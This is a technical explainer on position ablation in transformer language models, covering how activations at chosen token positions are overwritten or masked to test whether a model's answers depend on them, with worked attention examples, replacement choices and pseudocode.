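# Position ablation as a test of whether a model's reasoning depends on particular token positions

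## What position ablation is and what it tests

Position ablation tests whether a language model's answer depends on what the model computed at particular token positions. The experimenter runs the model on a problem, replaces its internal activations at the chosen positions with a value meant to remove the information they carry, lets the model finish, and compares the answer with the one from an unmodified run (the clean run). Researchers mostly use the method to study reasoning. Models often write out steps before they answer, and some experimental models reason in vectors that nobody can read as words. In both cases, it is an open question how much the answer depends on those steps. The method has no settled name, and much the same operation is also called step-wise intervention, thought ablation, latent replacement or activation patching. Much of the direct evidence comes from 2025 and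 2026 preprints on small or specially trained models.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, an open-weights model with 671 billion parameters, addition questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and had it answer with no written working. It got 54% right, and about 72% when there were a hundred or more dots between the question and the answer.

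The dots contain no information about Mozart. The model may have retrieved the number 35 while processing the dots, stored it at those positions, and used it later when adding 93. The dots might also have helped in a way that doesn't involve stored numbers, for instance by changing the format of the prompt. The two accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation. Overwriting the activations at the dots while leaving the dots in the prompt is a way to distinguish between the two. If the answer depends on a 35 stored there, the model should start to get the sum wrong.

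### How one position reaches another

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). A position is one place in that sequence, together with the activations that the model computes there. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which build up a vector at every position through a stack of layers. In slightly adapted notation, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at layer ℓ and position p as

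h[ℓ, p] = h[ℓ−1, p] + a[ℓ, p] + m[ℓ, p]

where a is the contribution of the attention sublayer and m that of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Every layer adds to the vector and none starts afresh, so researchers call the running total the residual stream.

The MLP works on each position separately. Attention is the only module that carries information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In attention, each position computes a query, compares it with the keys of its own and all earlier positions, and brings in a weighted sum of those positions' values, while a mask excludes later positions. A position's keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache, and each new token reads from it. Whatever the model computes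 at the dots can therefore reach the answer only if some later position reads the dots' keys and values.

Dots placed before the question cannot hold information about Mozart because the question comes later, and Brauer and colleagues found no gain from dots there. An ordinary transformer uses a position's top-layer vector only to predict the next token, and later positions have no access to it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes this vector at the end of the prompt as the only state from which the model can produce its next token, after attention has given that position access to everything before it.

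### Written steps, fillers and latent tokens

In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning in ordinary language, and each token it writes becomes part of its input. At each token's position, the model also computes hidden activations at every layer, and the information in them may not match what the visible text says.

A filler token is a token with no content, such as a dot, placed between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) treats fillers as an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning, in which the text reveals nothing while the hidden layers still compute something that later tokens use. There, a small Llama model with 34 million parameters did better with fillers than without on 3SUM, the task of finding three items in a list that sum to zero, and the gap widened as the lists grew to twelve items. But according to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues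 found in 2023 that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their written reasoning.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) defines latent tokens as final-layer hidden states at designated reasoning steps, used in place of words. The best-known design is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). In Coconut's latent mode, the model's last hidden state becomes its next input, in place of a word embedding. Training begins with written reasoning and replaces it in stages. At stage k, k × c latent tokens replace the first k written steps, where c is fixed. The loss covers only the remaining text, so it does not require a latent token to encode the sentence it replaced.

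CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both a teacher, which learns from written reasoning steps, and a student, which has six latent tokens in place of those steps. A loss term pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a CODI model built on the small GPT-2 scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for a version that wrote out its steps and 19.1% for one that learned to answer directly. In both designs, the top-layer vector, which later positions can't attend to in an ordinary transformer, becomes the input at the next latent position. CODI first passes it through a small extra network.

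### Decodable is not the same as used

A common way to investigate the dots is to look for the 35 with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a model's activations. If a probe recovers 35 from the activations at a dot, then 35 is decodable there, but the model may not use it. The number may lie in a direction that no later attention head reads, or the probe may have learned something that the model never computed. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) raise both worries in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and note that a representation may contain information "by coincidence".

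*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses the linguistic properties that probes find in its vectors. It erased a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors and measured how much the model's predictions changed. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model relied on the property.

A probe can either understate or overstate how much a token's activation affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found both errors in a vision transformer that counted squares and rectangles in synthetic images. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the tokens that covered objects, yet moving one such token's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image flipped the prediction from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but moving those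 activations did not change the prediction. At the output of the last layer, this is guaranteed by the architecture, because the prediction comes from a separate classification token. The experiment used only twenty image pairs in a toy setting, so it provides little evidence about how common these mismatches are.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reported a similar case in a reasoning model that solves Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes recovered task variables from the model, but removing the directions they found disturbed its behaviour about as little as removing random directions. Replacing the full state disturbed it much more. This is one reason to ablate whole positions, because the experimenter doesn't need to know how the model encodes information there. Probes can still find features that the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features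 that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than ablating features that mattered only to the probe.

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model with learned placeholder tokens in place of Coconut's fed-back vectors. Intermediate results of arithmetic problems could be decoded more often from the placeholders than from CODI's latent tokens, so decoding them does not show that a model is reasoning in its latent tokens. In written reasoning, any probe will probably decode 35 from the position just before the model writes "35". *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that such a probe may track what the model is about to write, which can differ from what it will conclude.

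### From reading activations to changing them

Doubts about probes encouraged researchers to intervene on models. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), credits Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 with first using a trained probe to steer a model's behaviour. In 2020 Vig and colleagues adopted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediary. They changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured how much of the shift from "she" to "he" passed through particular neurons and attention heads. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for where a model holds information. They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restored the original vector at a single layer and position. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of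 the right word by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of them. In 2023 Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which looks for where information moves by blocking one position from attending to another, without editing the vectors. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject cut the probability of the right word by up to 60%.

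Position ablation belongs to this family. In notation, the intervention is

do(h[ℓ, p] := v)

which means: at layer ℓ and position p, discard whatever the model computed and write the replacement value v. The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter has set, as opposed to one that merely turned up. The model then computes everything downstream in the usual way. The simplest measure of the effect is the accuracy of the clean run minus the accuracy under the intervention.

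Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, applied the operation to Coconut and CODI, setting one of six latent steps to zero at a time. They counted the flip rate, the share of problems on which the final answer changed. Several models reached 0.1 to 0.2 or more on GSM8K, while flip rates on a commonsense quiz mostly stayed below 0.1. (A flip can be from wrong to right, so this is not quite a loss of accuracy.)

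### Necessity and sufficiency

Position ablation tests whether activations at a position are necessary for an answer, meaning that the model, otherwise undisturbed, fails without them. Activations are sufficient if writing them into a run that would otherwise fail restores the answer, which is a different test. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested necessity by replacing activations with their average at five positions, one layer at a time, over 1,000 trials each, to find which positions a model needs to notice its own mistakes.

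Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose the answer position can get 35 only from the dots and 93 only from the question. Overwriting the dots then ruins the sum, but copying their clean activations into a run where noise has obscured the whole question does not restore 128, because the 93 is still missing. Now suppose the model also retrieves 35 at the word "died", and the answer position can take it from either place. Overwriting the dots then does no harm, but in a run where noise has obscured only Mozart's name, copying in their clean activations could be enough to restore the answer. So when an ablation has no effect, the position may still carry information that the model can also get elsewhere. A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because overwriting a position can cause general damage regardless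 of what it carried. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random information hurt the model more than the original amnesic method's targeted removal did.

Sufficiency is easy to show near the output. The top-layer vector at the last position always suffices for the next token, which is why Meng and colleagues call strong effects there unsurprising. Li and colleagues also use "sufficiency" in another sense, for the number of latent steps after which the right answer can be decoded. Being able to decode the answer early does not establish that the later steps do nothing.

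### Four meanings of "depends on this position"

Researchers may mean any of four things when they report that a model depends on a position, and a single ablation rarely settles which.

The answer may depend on the dots holding information specific to this problem, such as 35, Mozart's age at death. The natural test is a transplant, which replaces the activations at the dots with those from a different problem. Beethoven died at 56, so activations from the Beethoven version of the question should shift the model's answer from 128 towards 149. A shift towards 149 is better evidence of this dependence than just any wrong answer.

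Alternatively, the answer may need only normal activations at these positions, whatever information they carry. Later layers have learned to work with vectors of a usual size and direction, and some positions act as attention sinks, which receive spare attention without carrying information. In that case, replacing the activations with zeros would make the answer wrong, but replacing them with those from Beethoven's dots would not.

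A model may also depend on the position existing, regardless of its content. Deleting tokens tests this, but it removes content and structure together. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) separated the two by replacing the text between a model's thinking markers with padding tokens of equal length, which isolates the contribution of the written content. However, a capable model may still compute at the padding positions. Overwriting the activations there removes that computation as well as the written content.

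Finally, a model may have needed the position during training even if it no longer does. Aswal and colleagues removed the latent tokens at test time from Coconut models built on GPT-2 small. Accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task of following links through a graph, and fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The graph model learned its task through a curriculum of latent tokens and could then perform it without them, but only retraining could show whether it could have learned the task without them. Their control, trained on the same curriculum with learned placeholders instead of fed-back vectors, reached 95.4% on the graph task, which suggests that the vectors contributed little even to the learning.

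These claims do not rank neatly from weak to strong, because a model may use a position when it is present and solve the problem another way when it is removed. When Aswal and colleagues removed the latent tokens from a Coconut variant trained on mixed curriculum stages, its arithmetic score rose from 30.8% to 39.1%, possibly because the model had kept the habit of writing out steps. They therefore also used causal tracing on the graph task, with the latent tokens present. Restoring the clean activations at those positions recovered none of the model's original behaviour, so ablation and causal tracing agree on that task.

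## Choosing the positions and carrying out the intervention

The experimenter should decide which positions to overwrite before looking at any ablation results. Suppose the Mozart prompt has a hundred dots, and someone ablates them one at a time and reports the dot whose ablation lowers accuracy the most. One dot will show the largest drop even if the model's reasoning depends on none of them, because accuracy on a finite set of problems varies by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of the hundred would look significant.

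### Three ways to choose

The simplest rule selects positions by token type, which for the Mozart question might mean "all the dots". *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) labels the tokens in written GSM8K solutions by type, such as entities ("Janet", "ducks"), verbs ("eats") and equals signs. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, sorts positions into images, instructions, prompt template and actions. Such a rule depends only on the input, so the results can't influence which positions are chosen.

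The experimenter can also choose the positions with a probe or some other measure, using one set of problems to choose them and another to test them. If a probe decodes Mozart's age best at the last ten dots on the first set, the experimenter ablates those ten dots on the second. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) kept their examples separate in this way in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, using 500 to find each circuit, a small subnetwork that carries out a task, and another 500 to test it. A probe may still identify the wrong positions, since the model may not use information where it is easiest to decode.

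With latent tokens, the natural unit to intervene on is the reasoning step, and the choice of step can decide the result. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model with six latent tokens between a start marker and an end marker, on problems that require an intermediate result. It paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, then copied activations from one to the other at a single position. Copying at the start marker produced the source problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first latent token, 71.5% at the second, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth. Testing only the sixth, because it is nearest the answer, would have suggested that the answer doesn't depend on the latent tokens. With so few positions, it's better to test and report them all.

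### Aligning positions across problems

Averaging over problems requires a rule for finding the positions that play the same role in each. "Mozart" and "Ludwig van Beethoven" take up different numbers of tokens, so the twelfth token of a question about one may play a different role from the twelfth token of a question about the other.

Haklay and colleagues divide every example into labelled spans of consecutive tokens, using a rule they call a dataset schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is labelled Subject, and the longer "Black Plague" gets the same label in another sentence. The spans must come in the same order in every example, and each token must belong to exactly one span. The method adds up the effects within each span, then averages these sums over examples.

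A schema for the Mozart questions might have spans for the opening words, the person, "died plus", the number to add, the question mark, the dots and the answer cue. The experimenter can then ablate the whole person span or only its last token, which every problem has, however long the name. Geva and colleagues focused on the last token of the subject because it is the only subject token that can attend to all the others.

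The schema's main restriction is its fixed order. Haklay and colleagues used one task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Other prompts put John first, and the researchers had to treat the two orders as separate datasets. Written reasoning will often break this restriction, because a model may add before multiplying in one solution and multiply first in another. A narrower rule, such as "the equals sign of the last calculation", might still work in these cases.

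Spans can also be too coarse. Another task in the same paper asks for a plausible end date, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The human-written schema separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. A schema that a language model wrote without help put all four digits in one span, and small circuits found with it reproduced the full model's behaviour less well. The language model did better when it was also told which tokens most influenced the studied model's output. Tokenisation matters too. Llama-3-8B splits a year into three digits and then one, and it scored 0% on this task, so the paper used only GPT-2 small for it.

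Summing a component's effects over positions may hide them, because a helpful effect at one position can cancel an equally harmful one at another. When Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by importance, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1%, while changing the data sample changed 3.9%. This is a reason to report ablation results for each span before pooling them.

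### Where to intervene

**Input embedding.** The earliest place to intervene is h[0, p], the vector that enters the first layer. Overwriting it removes the token's identity, but the model still computes at that position, and attention still brings in information from earlier positions. A dot's embedding contains nothing about Mozart, so replacing it can't directly remove a 35 that the model puts there in a later layer. This edit is better suited to testing whether the model depends on a token's own content. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens in factual sentences with a constant, which they fitted on 60% of the data and tested on the other 40%. The average probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the right word fell from 30.6% to 8.7%.

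In Coconut and CODI, overwriting the input at a latent position removes what the previous step passed on through the feedback loop, but the model can still read the keys and values of earlier latent positions.

**Residual stream at one layer.** Overwriting h[ℓ, p] removes what the position has accumulated by layer ℓ. Later positions can still read the original information in layers 1 to ℓ, because the keys and values there are computed from vectors below the edit. Attention in layers ℓ+1 and above can also refill the position from the question. Suppose the model normally retrieves 35 at the dots in layer 10 and the answer position reads it in layer 15. If the edit is at layer 5, the model may still retrieve 35 as usual. If it is at layer 20, the answer position has already read 35.

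In a synthetic task where a written rationale comes before a claim, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) ran the model on one rationale while replacing the activations at its positions with those from a different rationale. When the replacement came after the first layer, 73.4% of the predicted claims followed the replacement activations, but 25.0% still followed the text. If the two sequences differed only in the rationale, the text could have influenced those claims only through the first layer's attention, which had moved information from the rationale to later positions before the edit.

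**Residual stream at every layer.** Overwriting the position at every layer, starting from the embedding, closes both routes, because later positions then receive only keys and values computed from the replacement. The position can still take up attention, and any copy of the information elsewhere in the prompt remains. To stop only the refilling, the experimenter can set the updates at the position to zero for several consecutive layers. Geva and colleagues did this for ten layers, separately for attention and MLP updates, to find out which of them supplied facts about the subject.

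**KV cache.** The experimenter can also overwrite the stored keys and values at p after the model has processed the prompt. This affects the computation at newly generated tokens, but not at the prompt positions, which the model has already processed. The last prompt position predicts the first token of the answer, so if the model writes "128" as a single token, the edit comes too late to affect it.

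An attention mask, as used in attention knockout, stops chosen later positions from reading position p. Before the softmax, the mask adds 0 to an attention score to keep the connection, or minus infinity to block it. Researchers usually block several layers at once, because information blocked in one layer may pass in the next. Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocked the last two layers of its small model for the same reason. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked overlapping windows of four layers, and also all layers together. As a control, it blocked other kinds of connection in the same layers.

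It's worth checking that a mask took effect. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) measured exactly zero attention on masked keys at every layer in all 48 conditions that used a mask. *MEMENTO* (2026) reports that none of the production inference frameworks it considered has built-in support for custom masks that change during generation, so its experiments needed modified software.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* rejects masking for written reasoning because the end position is unknown until the model finishes reasoning, and concludes that padding is the only practical way to ablate reasoning after the fact. That conclusion seems too strong, since a second run can apply either a mask or padding once the text is complete. *MEMENTO* even masks blocks of reasoning during generation, each one after the model has finished writing a summary of it.

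Deleting a token removes its position along with its content and renumbers every token after it. Deleting a hundred dots between the question and the answer moves the answer a hundred positions closer to the question, and that change alone may affect the model's output. If the software lets the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers, deletion is equivalent to masking the dots from every later position at every layer.

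These choices can greatly change the result. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) compared several edits to one latent-reasoning model on problems it had solved using its latent steps. Skipping the latent step lowered accuracy from 100% to 81.0%, while keeping the step but zeroing its input lowered it to 33.3%. A random vector of normal length did less harm than either. The 81.0% and 33.3% figures would fit a sample of 21 problems, so the sample may have been small.

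### Total and direct effects

In the Mozart prompt, a few tokens such as "Answer:" may stand between the dots and the place where the model predicts the number. Those tokens can read the dots and store their own copy of the 35. An ablation can remove the copy too or leave it in place, which gives two measures:

total effect = accuracy of the clean run − accuracy when the dots are overwritten and every later position is recomputed

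direct effect = accuracy of the clean run − accuracy when only the answer position can't read the dots

Overwriting the residual stream during the run measures a total effect, at least for the layers above the edit. The step-wise intervention of Li and colleagues also measures a total effect, because the model recomputes all later latent steps. Blocking attention from the answer position to the dots at every layer measures a direct effect. No earlier position attends to the answer position, so the activations at the positions between the dots and the answer are the same as in the clean run.

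A small direct effect therefore doesn't show that the dots are unnecessary. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found copies of this kind in factual sentences, which contain a subject and a relation such as "is owned by". It stopped every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then measured how strongly the relation tokens pushed the model towards the right word. The right word's average rank in the vocabulary worsened from 1,278 to 1,446, so some information about the subject had evidently passed into the earlier relation tokens.

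*MEMENTO* gives a better idea of how much such copies can matter. The paper trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weights model, to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. Once a summary is complete, the software masks the block, so later tokens can attend to the summary but not the block. But the model computed the summary's keys and values while it could still attend to the block. In a second condition, the software recomputed them with the block masked and kept the summary's wording the same. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, was 66.1% with the original keys and values and 50.8% with the recomputed ones. Later tokens could not attend to the blocks in either condition, so the gap suggests that a good deal of information from the blocks reached them through the summaries' activations.

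The test has only 30 problems, and the two figures come from 64 and 8 repetitions. The model had also never been trained on summaries computed without their blocks, so part of the drop may come from general damage.

If the model writes more text after the ablated position, the experimenter must also decide whether to keep that text fixed. If the model is allowed to continue freely, the measured effect includes the effect of any different steps it then writes. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* kept the sequence fixed and recomputed only the probability of the final decision. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different effects, so a study should report which it used.

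### Zeroing a key is different from masking it

A zeroed position can receive more attention than it did before. For example, an attention head might give three positions scores of 4, −1 and −2. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, giving 54.60, 0.37 and 0.14, and divides each result by their sum, about 55.1. The third position gets 0.14 / 55.1, or about 0.25% of the attention.

Setting the third position's key to zero makes its score 0, because any query multiplied by a zero key gives zero. But e⁰ is 1, which is larger than 0.14, so the position's share rises to 1 / 55.97, or 1.8%. Masking the position instead makes its score minus infinity and its share exactly zero.

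| Share of attention | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 99.1% | 0.67% | 0.25% |
| Key at position 3 set to zero | 97.6% | 0.66% | 1.8% |
| Position 3 masked | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0% |

The difference is small with one position. But if a hundred dots replace position 3 and each scores −2, together they get 20% of the attention in the clean run. Zeroing their keys raises that to 65%. If their values are also zeroed, the dots contribute nothing, and the head's output shrinks to about a third of what masking would give. The answer might then change even if the dots never held anything useful. In a trained model, the size of this effect depends on the actual scores, so it has to be measured.

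Haklay and colleagues describe the separate effects of changing the value, key or query. Changing the value at a position alters what that position contributes but does not change any attention shares. Changing its key alters one score and, through the softmax, every share. Changing a query alters all the scores of the position doing the reading. To remove content while disturbing attention as little as possible, the experimenter can therefore overwrite only the values.

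### What a zero input embedding does

Zeroing the input embedding doesn't produce an empty position. Consider a model without bias terms, as in the equations of Geva and colleagues, and set the embedding at position 50 to zero. In the first layer, its query is zero, so its score with every position it can read is zero too. Equal scores give equal shares, and each of the fifty positions gets 1/50. The position's own value is zero, but the other 49 are not. The head therefore adds

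(1/50) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₄₉)

to the position, after the usual output matrix. After one layer, the supposedly empty dot holds a blurred average of everything before it, including Mozart's name. From the second layer on it has a non-zero query and can look for particular information again. Overwriting the position at every layer prevents this.

The result of zeroing a vector depends on the architecture. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, and a rotated zero vector is still zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that rotary models add no position vector at the input, whereas GPT-2 adds a learned one. Zeroing only the token embedding in GPT-2 therefore leaves the position vector in place. Bias terms also make the query non-zero, and schemes that penalise distant positions make attention uneven even when the query is zero.

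### Why the first token is usually left alone

In many layers, the first token acts as an attention sink, meaning it receives a large share of the attention whatever token it is. The shares must add up to 100%, so a head still distributes all its attention even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token typically has extremely large activations in certain layers.

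Suppose position 1 in the example with three scores is a sink. Masking it leaves scores of −1 and −2, and the shares of positions 2 and 3 jump from 0.67% and 0.25% to 73% and 27%. The head now adds a large contribution from positions it normally almost ignores. If this happens in many heads at once, accuracy may collapse for reasons unrelated to the problem being solved. Zeroing the first token's embedding in a model without biases is also drastic, because the token can read only itself, so it stays at zero through every layer and can't develop its usual large activations.

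Ablating the first token usually reveals little. It can't attend to later tokens, and it is often the same marker in every problem, so it can't hold an intermediate result.

The sink may not always be where the experimenter expects. When the input was a single repeated token, three models with rotary position embeddings (Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) had no sink at the first token, but GPT-2 had one. For an unusual prompt, it's worth checking the clean run's attention before deciding which positions to leave out.

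### An example: zeroing punctuation

Some researchers suspect that punctuation marks act as sinks or places to store summaries. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested this with position ablation on GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B. They used the RuleTaker task, which gives facts and rules and then asks a question, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is true, false or unknown. The models initially scored between 27% and 45%, so the researchers fine-tuned them, which raised accuracy to 96% for GPT-2 and Gemma and 93% for DeepSeek.

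They chose the positions by token type, taking every full stop and the question mark. To test necessity, they set the output of one layer to zero at those positions and let the model finish. To test sufficiency, they zeroed the layer's output at all the remaining positions instead. They repeated both tests at each layer.

In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In DeepSeek it was both only in the first layer. In Gemma it was not both in any layer, though it was sufficient in three. The paper shows the accuracies after ablation only as curves, and describes GPT-2's in the necessity test as "dramatically low". In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, and the question mark in layer 4 and the last five layers.

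An experiment by Chauhan and colleagues supports the idea that full stops store summaries in the early layers. They copied the activation at the first full stop of one prompt into a second prompt, then asked the model about the first sentence of the source prompt. DeepSeek answered as if it had read that sentence in a little over 20% of cases at most layers, but in about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while copying had little effect in Gemma.

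The result for the question mark is harder to interpret. The question comes last in the prompt format, and the paper doesn't specify the position from which it reads the answer. If that position is the question mark, then zeroing it in a late layer destroys the output directly, and keeping it alone is enough to preserve the output because it has already received the information it needs from the other positions. The experiment also had no control that zeroed the same number of ordinary words.

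The results for Gemma and DeepSeek don't rule out a role for punctuation either. Each edit affected only one layer, so later tokens could still attend to the punctuation marks' keys and values in earlier layers, and later layers could restore information at the punctuation positions. The paper suggests that models with longer context windows may spread information more widely, but describes its explanations as speculative. Ablating the marks at all layers would be a stronger test.

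### The procedure in code

This pseudocode measures both effects for one problem. `S` is the set of positions to ablate, `v` holds a replacement value for each layer, and layer 0 is the input embedding.

```
S = find_span(problem, "dots")         # rule fixed before any results
answer = last_position(problem)        # predicts the answer token

clean = run(model, problem)

# Total effect: overwrite S at every layer, recompute what follows
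def overwrite(h, layer):
    h[S] = v[layer]
    return h
total = run(model, problem, edit_residual=overwrite)

# Direct effect: only the answer position loses access to S
def block(scores, layer):
    scores[answer, S] = -infinity      # before the softmax
    return scores
direct = run(model, problem, edit_scores=block)

check total.h[before S] == clean.h[before S]
check direct.attention[answer, S] == 0
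record correct(clean) - correct(total)
record correct(clean) - correct(direct)
```

The first check works because no position can attend to a later one, so an edit at the dots can't change anything before them, apart from rounding differences. If the answer has several tokens, the overwriting should happen once, while the model processes the prompt. The block on attention must be applied again for each new answer token, because each one attends to the cache again.

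## Choosing what to put in place of the activation

The pseudocode above doesn't specify `v`. Ideally, the replacement would remove any information the dots carry about Mozart and disturb nothing else. No value is sure to do that, because whatever is put at the position will affect later layers. Two 2026 studies of latent tokens reached opposite conclusions from similar results, and in both, accuracy collapsed when the replacement was zeros.

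### The usual replacements

Write h_i[ℓ, p] for the activation at layer ℓ and position p when the model runs on problem i. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros:

v = 0

Zeros remove everything at the position, including the parts that are the same for every problem.

Mean ablation writes in the average over N reference problems:

v[ℓ, p] = (h₁[ℓ, p] + h₂[ℓ, p] + … + h_N[ℓ, p]) / N

Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of reference problems removes what varies between those problems and keeps what they share, so the choice of reference problems determines what the ablation tests. If they ask about many people's ages at death, the mean at a dot no longer encodes that Mozart died at 35, but it may still encode that the task is to add something to an age at death. If they all ask about Mozart and differ only in the number to add, the mean keeps the 35. If they are ordinary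 web text, the mean loses both the task and the 35, and the model may fail only because the task is missing. The reference problems should also be separate from the test problems, because otherwise each mean contains a little of the activation it is supposed to remove.

The formula gives every position its own mean, which only makes sense if each position plays the same role in every problem. Dots and latent tokens usually do, but in written reasoning the fiftieth token may be a digit in one solution and a comma in the next, so the experimenter has to average over positions as well as problems. This pooled mean also erases the differences between positions, which may lower accuracy.

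A resampled activation comes from one other problem, j, chosen at random:

v[ℓ, p] = h_j[ℓ, p]

It removes the same problem-specific information as the mean does, but puts another problem's information in its place. The model really does compute this value at this position, though never after this question. When overwriting several positions or layers, the experimenter should take them all from the same problem, since a 56 at one dot and a 77 at the next may be a combination that no run produces. It also helps to average over several draws, because another problem may happen to share the right number. (If the experimenter picks the other problem in order to predict a particular wrong answer, the operation is a transplant.)

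Matched noise has a normal length but a random direction:

v = r × ε / ‖ε‖

Here ε is a vector of independent random numbers, ‖ε‖ is its length, and r is the typical length of an activation at that position. It's better to use the same r for every problem, because the length of the original activation may carry information. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues instead added noise to the original vector, which leaves part of the original in place. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, as opposed to a total ablation, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the problem.

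The last candidate is the optimal constant, which Li and Janson introduced:

v* = the v that minimises the average of L(M_v(x), M(x))

M(x) is the model's output on problem x in the clean run, M_v(x) is its output when v replaces the activation, and the loss L measures how much the two outputs differ. No formula gives v* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They use the same constant for every problem, so it can't store a different value for each one, such as 35 for Mozart and 56 for Beethoven.

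### How far each one takes the model from familiar states

A network learns to handle the activations that arise during training. Other activations are called out-of-distribution, and later layers may not respond sensibly to them.

A decomposition from Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, helps in comparing the replacements. It splits an activation into the mean μ and the deviation δ that is particular to one problem:

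h_i = μ + δ_i

Zeros remove both parts, while the mean removes only δ. Suppose that μ has length 3, that every δ has length 4, and that they are all perpendicular to each other, as unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly are. Each activation then has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement | Length | Distance from the original | What it keeps |
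|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 4 | The shared part |
| Zeros | 0 | 5 | Nothing |
| Resampled | 5 | 5.7 | The shared part and the normal length |
| Matched noise | 5 | 7.1 | The normal length |

The optimal constant has no row because its position depends on how the rest of the model responds.

A replacement's distance from the original activation doesn't predict well how much it will disrupt the model. A zero vector is closer to the original than a resampled activation is, but the resampled activation is the same as, or very similar to, one the model has processed before. Most transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before each sublayer, so a mean that is 40% too short may do little harm. A zero vector has no direction to rescale. If it is inserted at the input, the first layer's update makes up the whole vector instead of being a small addition to a larger one, as it normally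 would be.

A mean activation can also be unlike those the model normally produces. If the model represents "true" as +1 in some direction and "false" as −1, the mean over an equal number of each is 0, a value that may never occur in a clean run. A resampled activation would be +1 or −1, which do occur in clean runs, but it would be wrong half the time.

### Deleting information and injecting it

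Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can lower performance. It may delete information that the model needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also "spoof" the later computation by inserting different information. Beethoven's activations at the dots might lead the model to treat the question as one about Beethoven, or they might conflict with Mozart's name elsewhere in the prompt and put later layers in a state that did not occur in training. Either kind of spoofing lowers performance more than losing the 35 alone would.

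Every total ablation deletes all the information that the activation holds about the particular problem, so any difference in damage between two of them must come from spoofing. Li and Janson conclude that the best estimate of the deleted information's importance is the smallest damage that any total ablation can cause, and they prove that the optimal constant achieves it. The optimal constant minimizes g(v), the average loss after replacing the activation with the constant v. A method that draws v at random, independently of the problem, has an expected loss equal to the average of g over its draws, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. Zeros and the mean are constants, so their loss can't go below it either.

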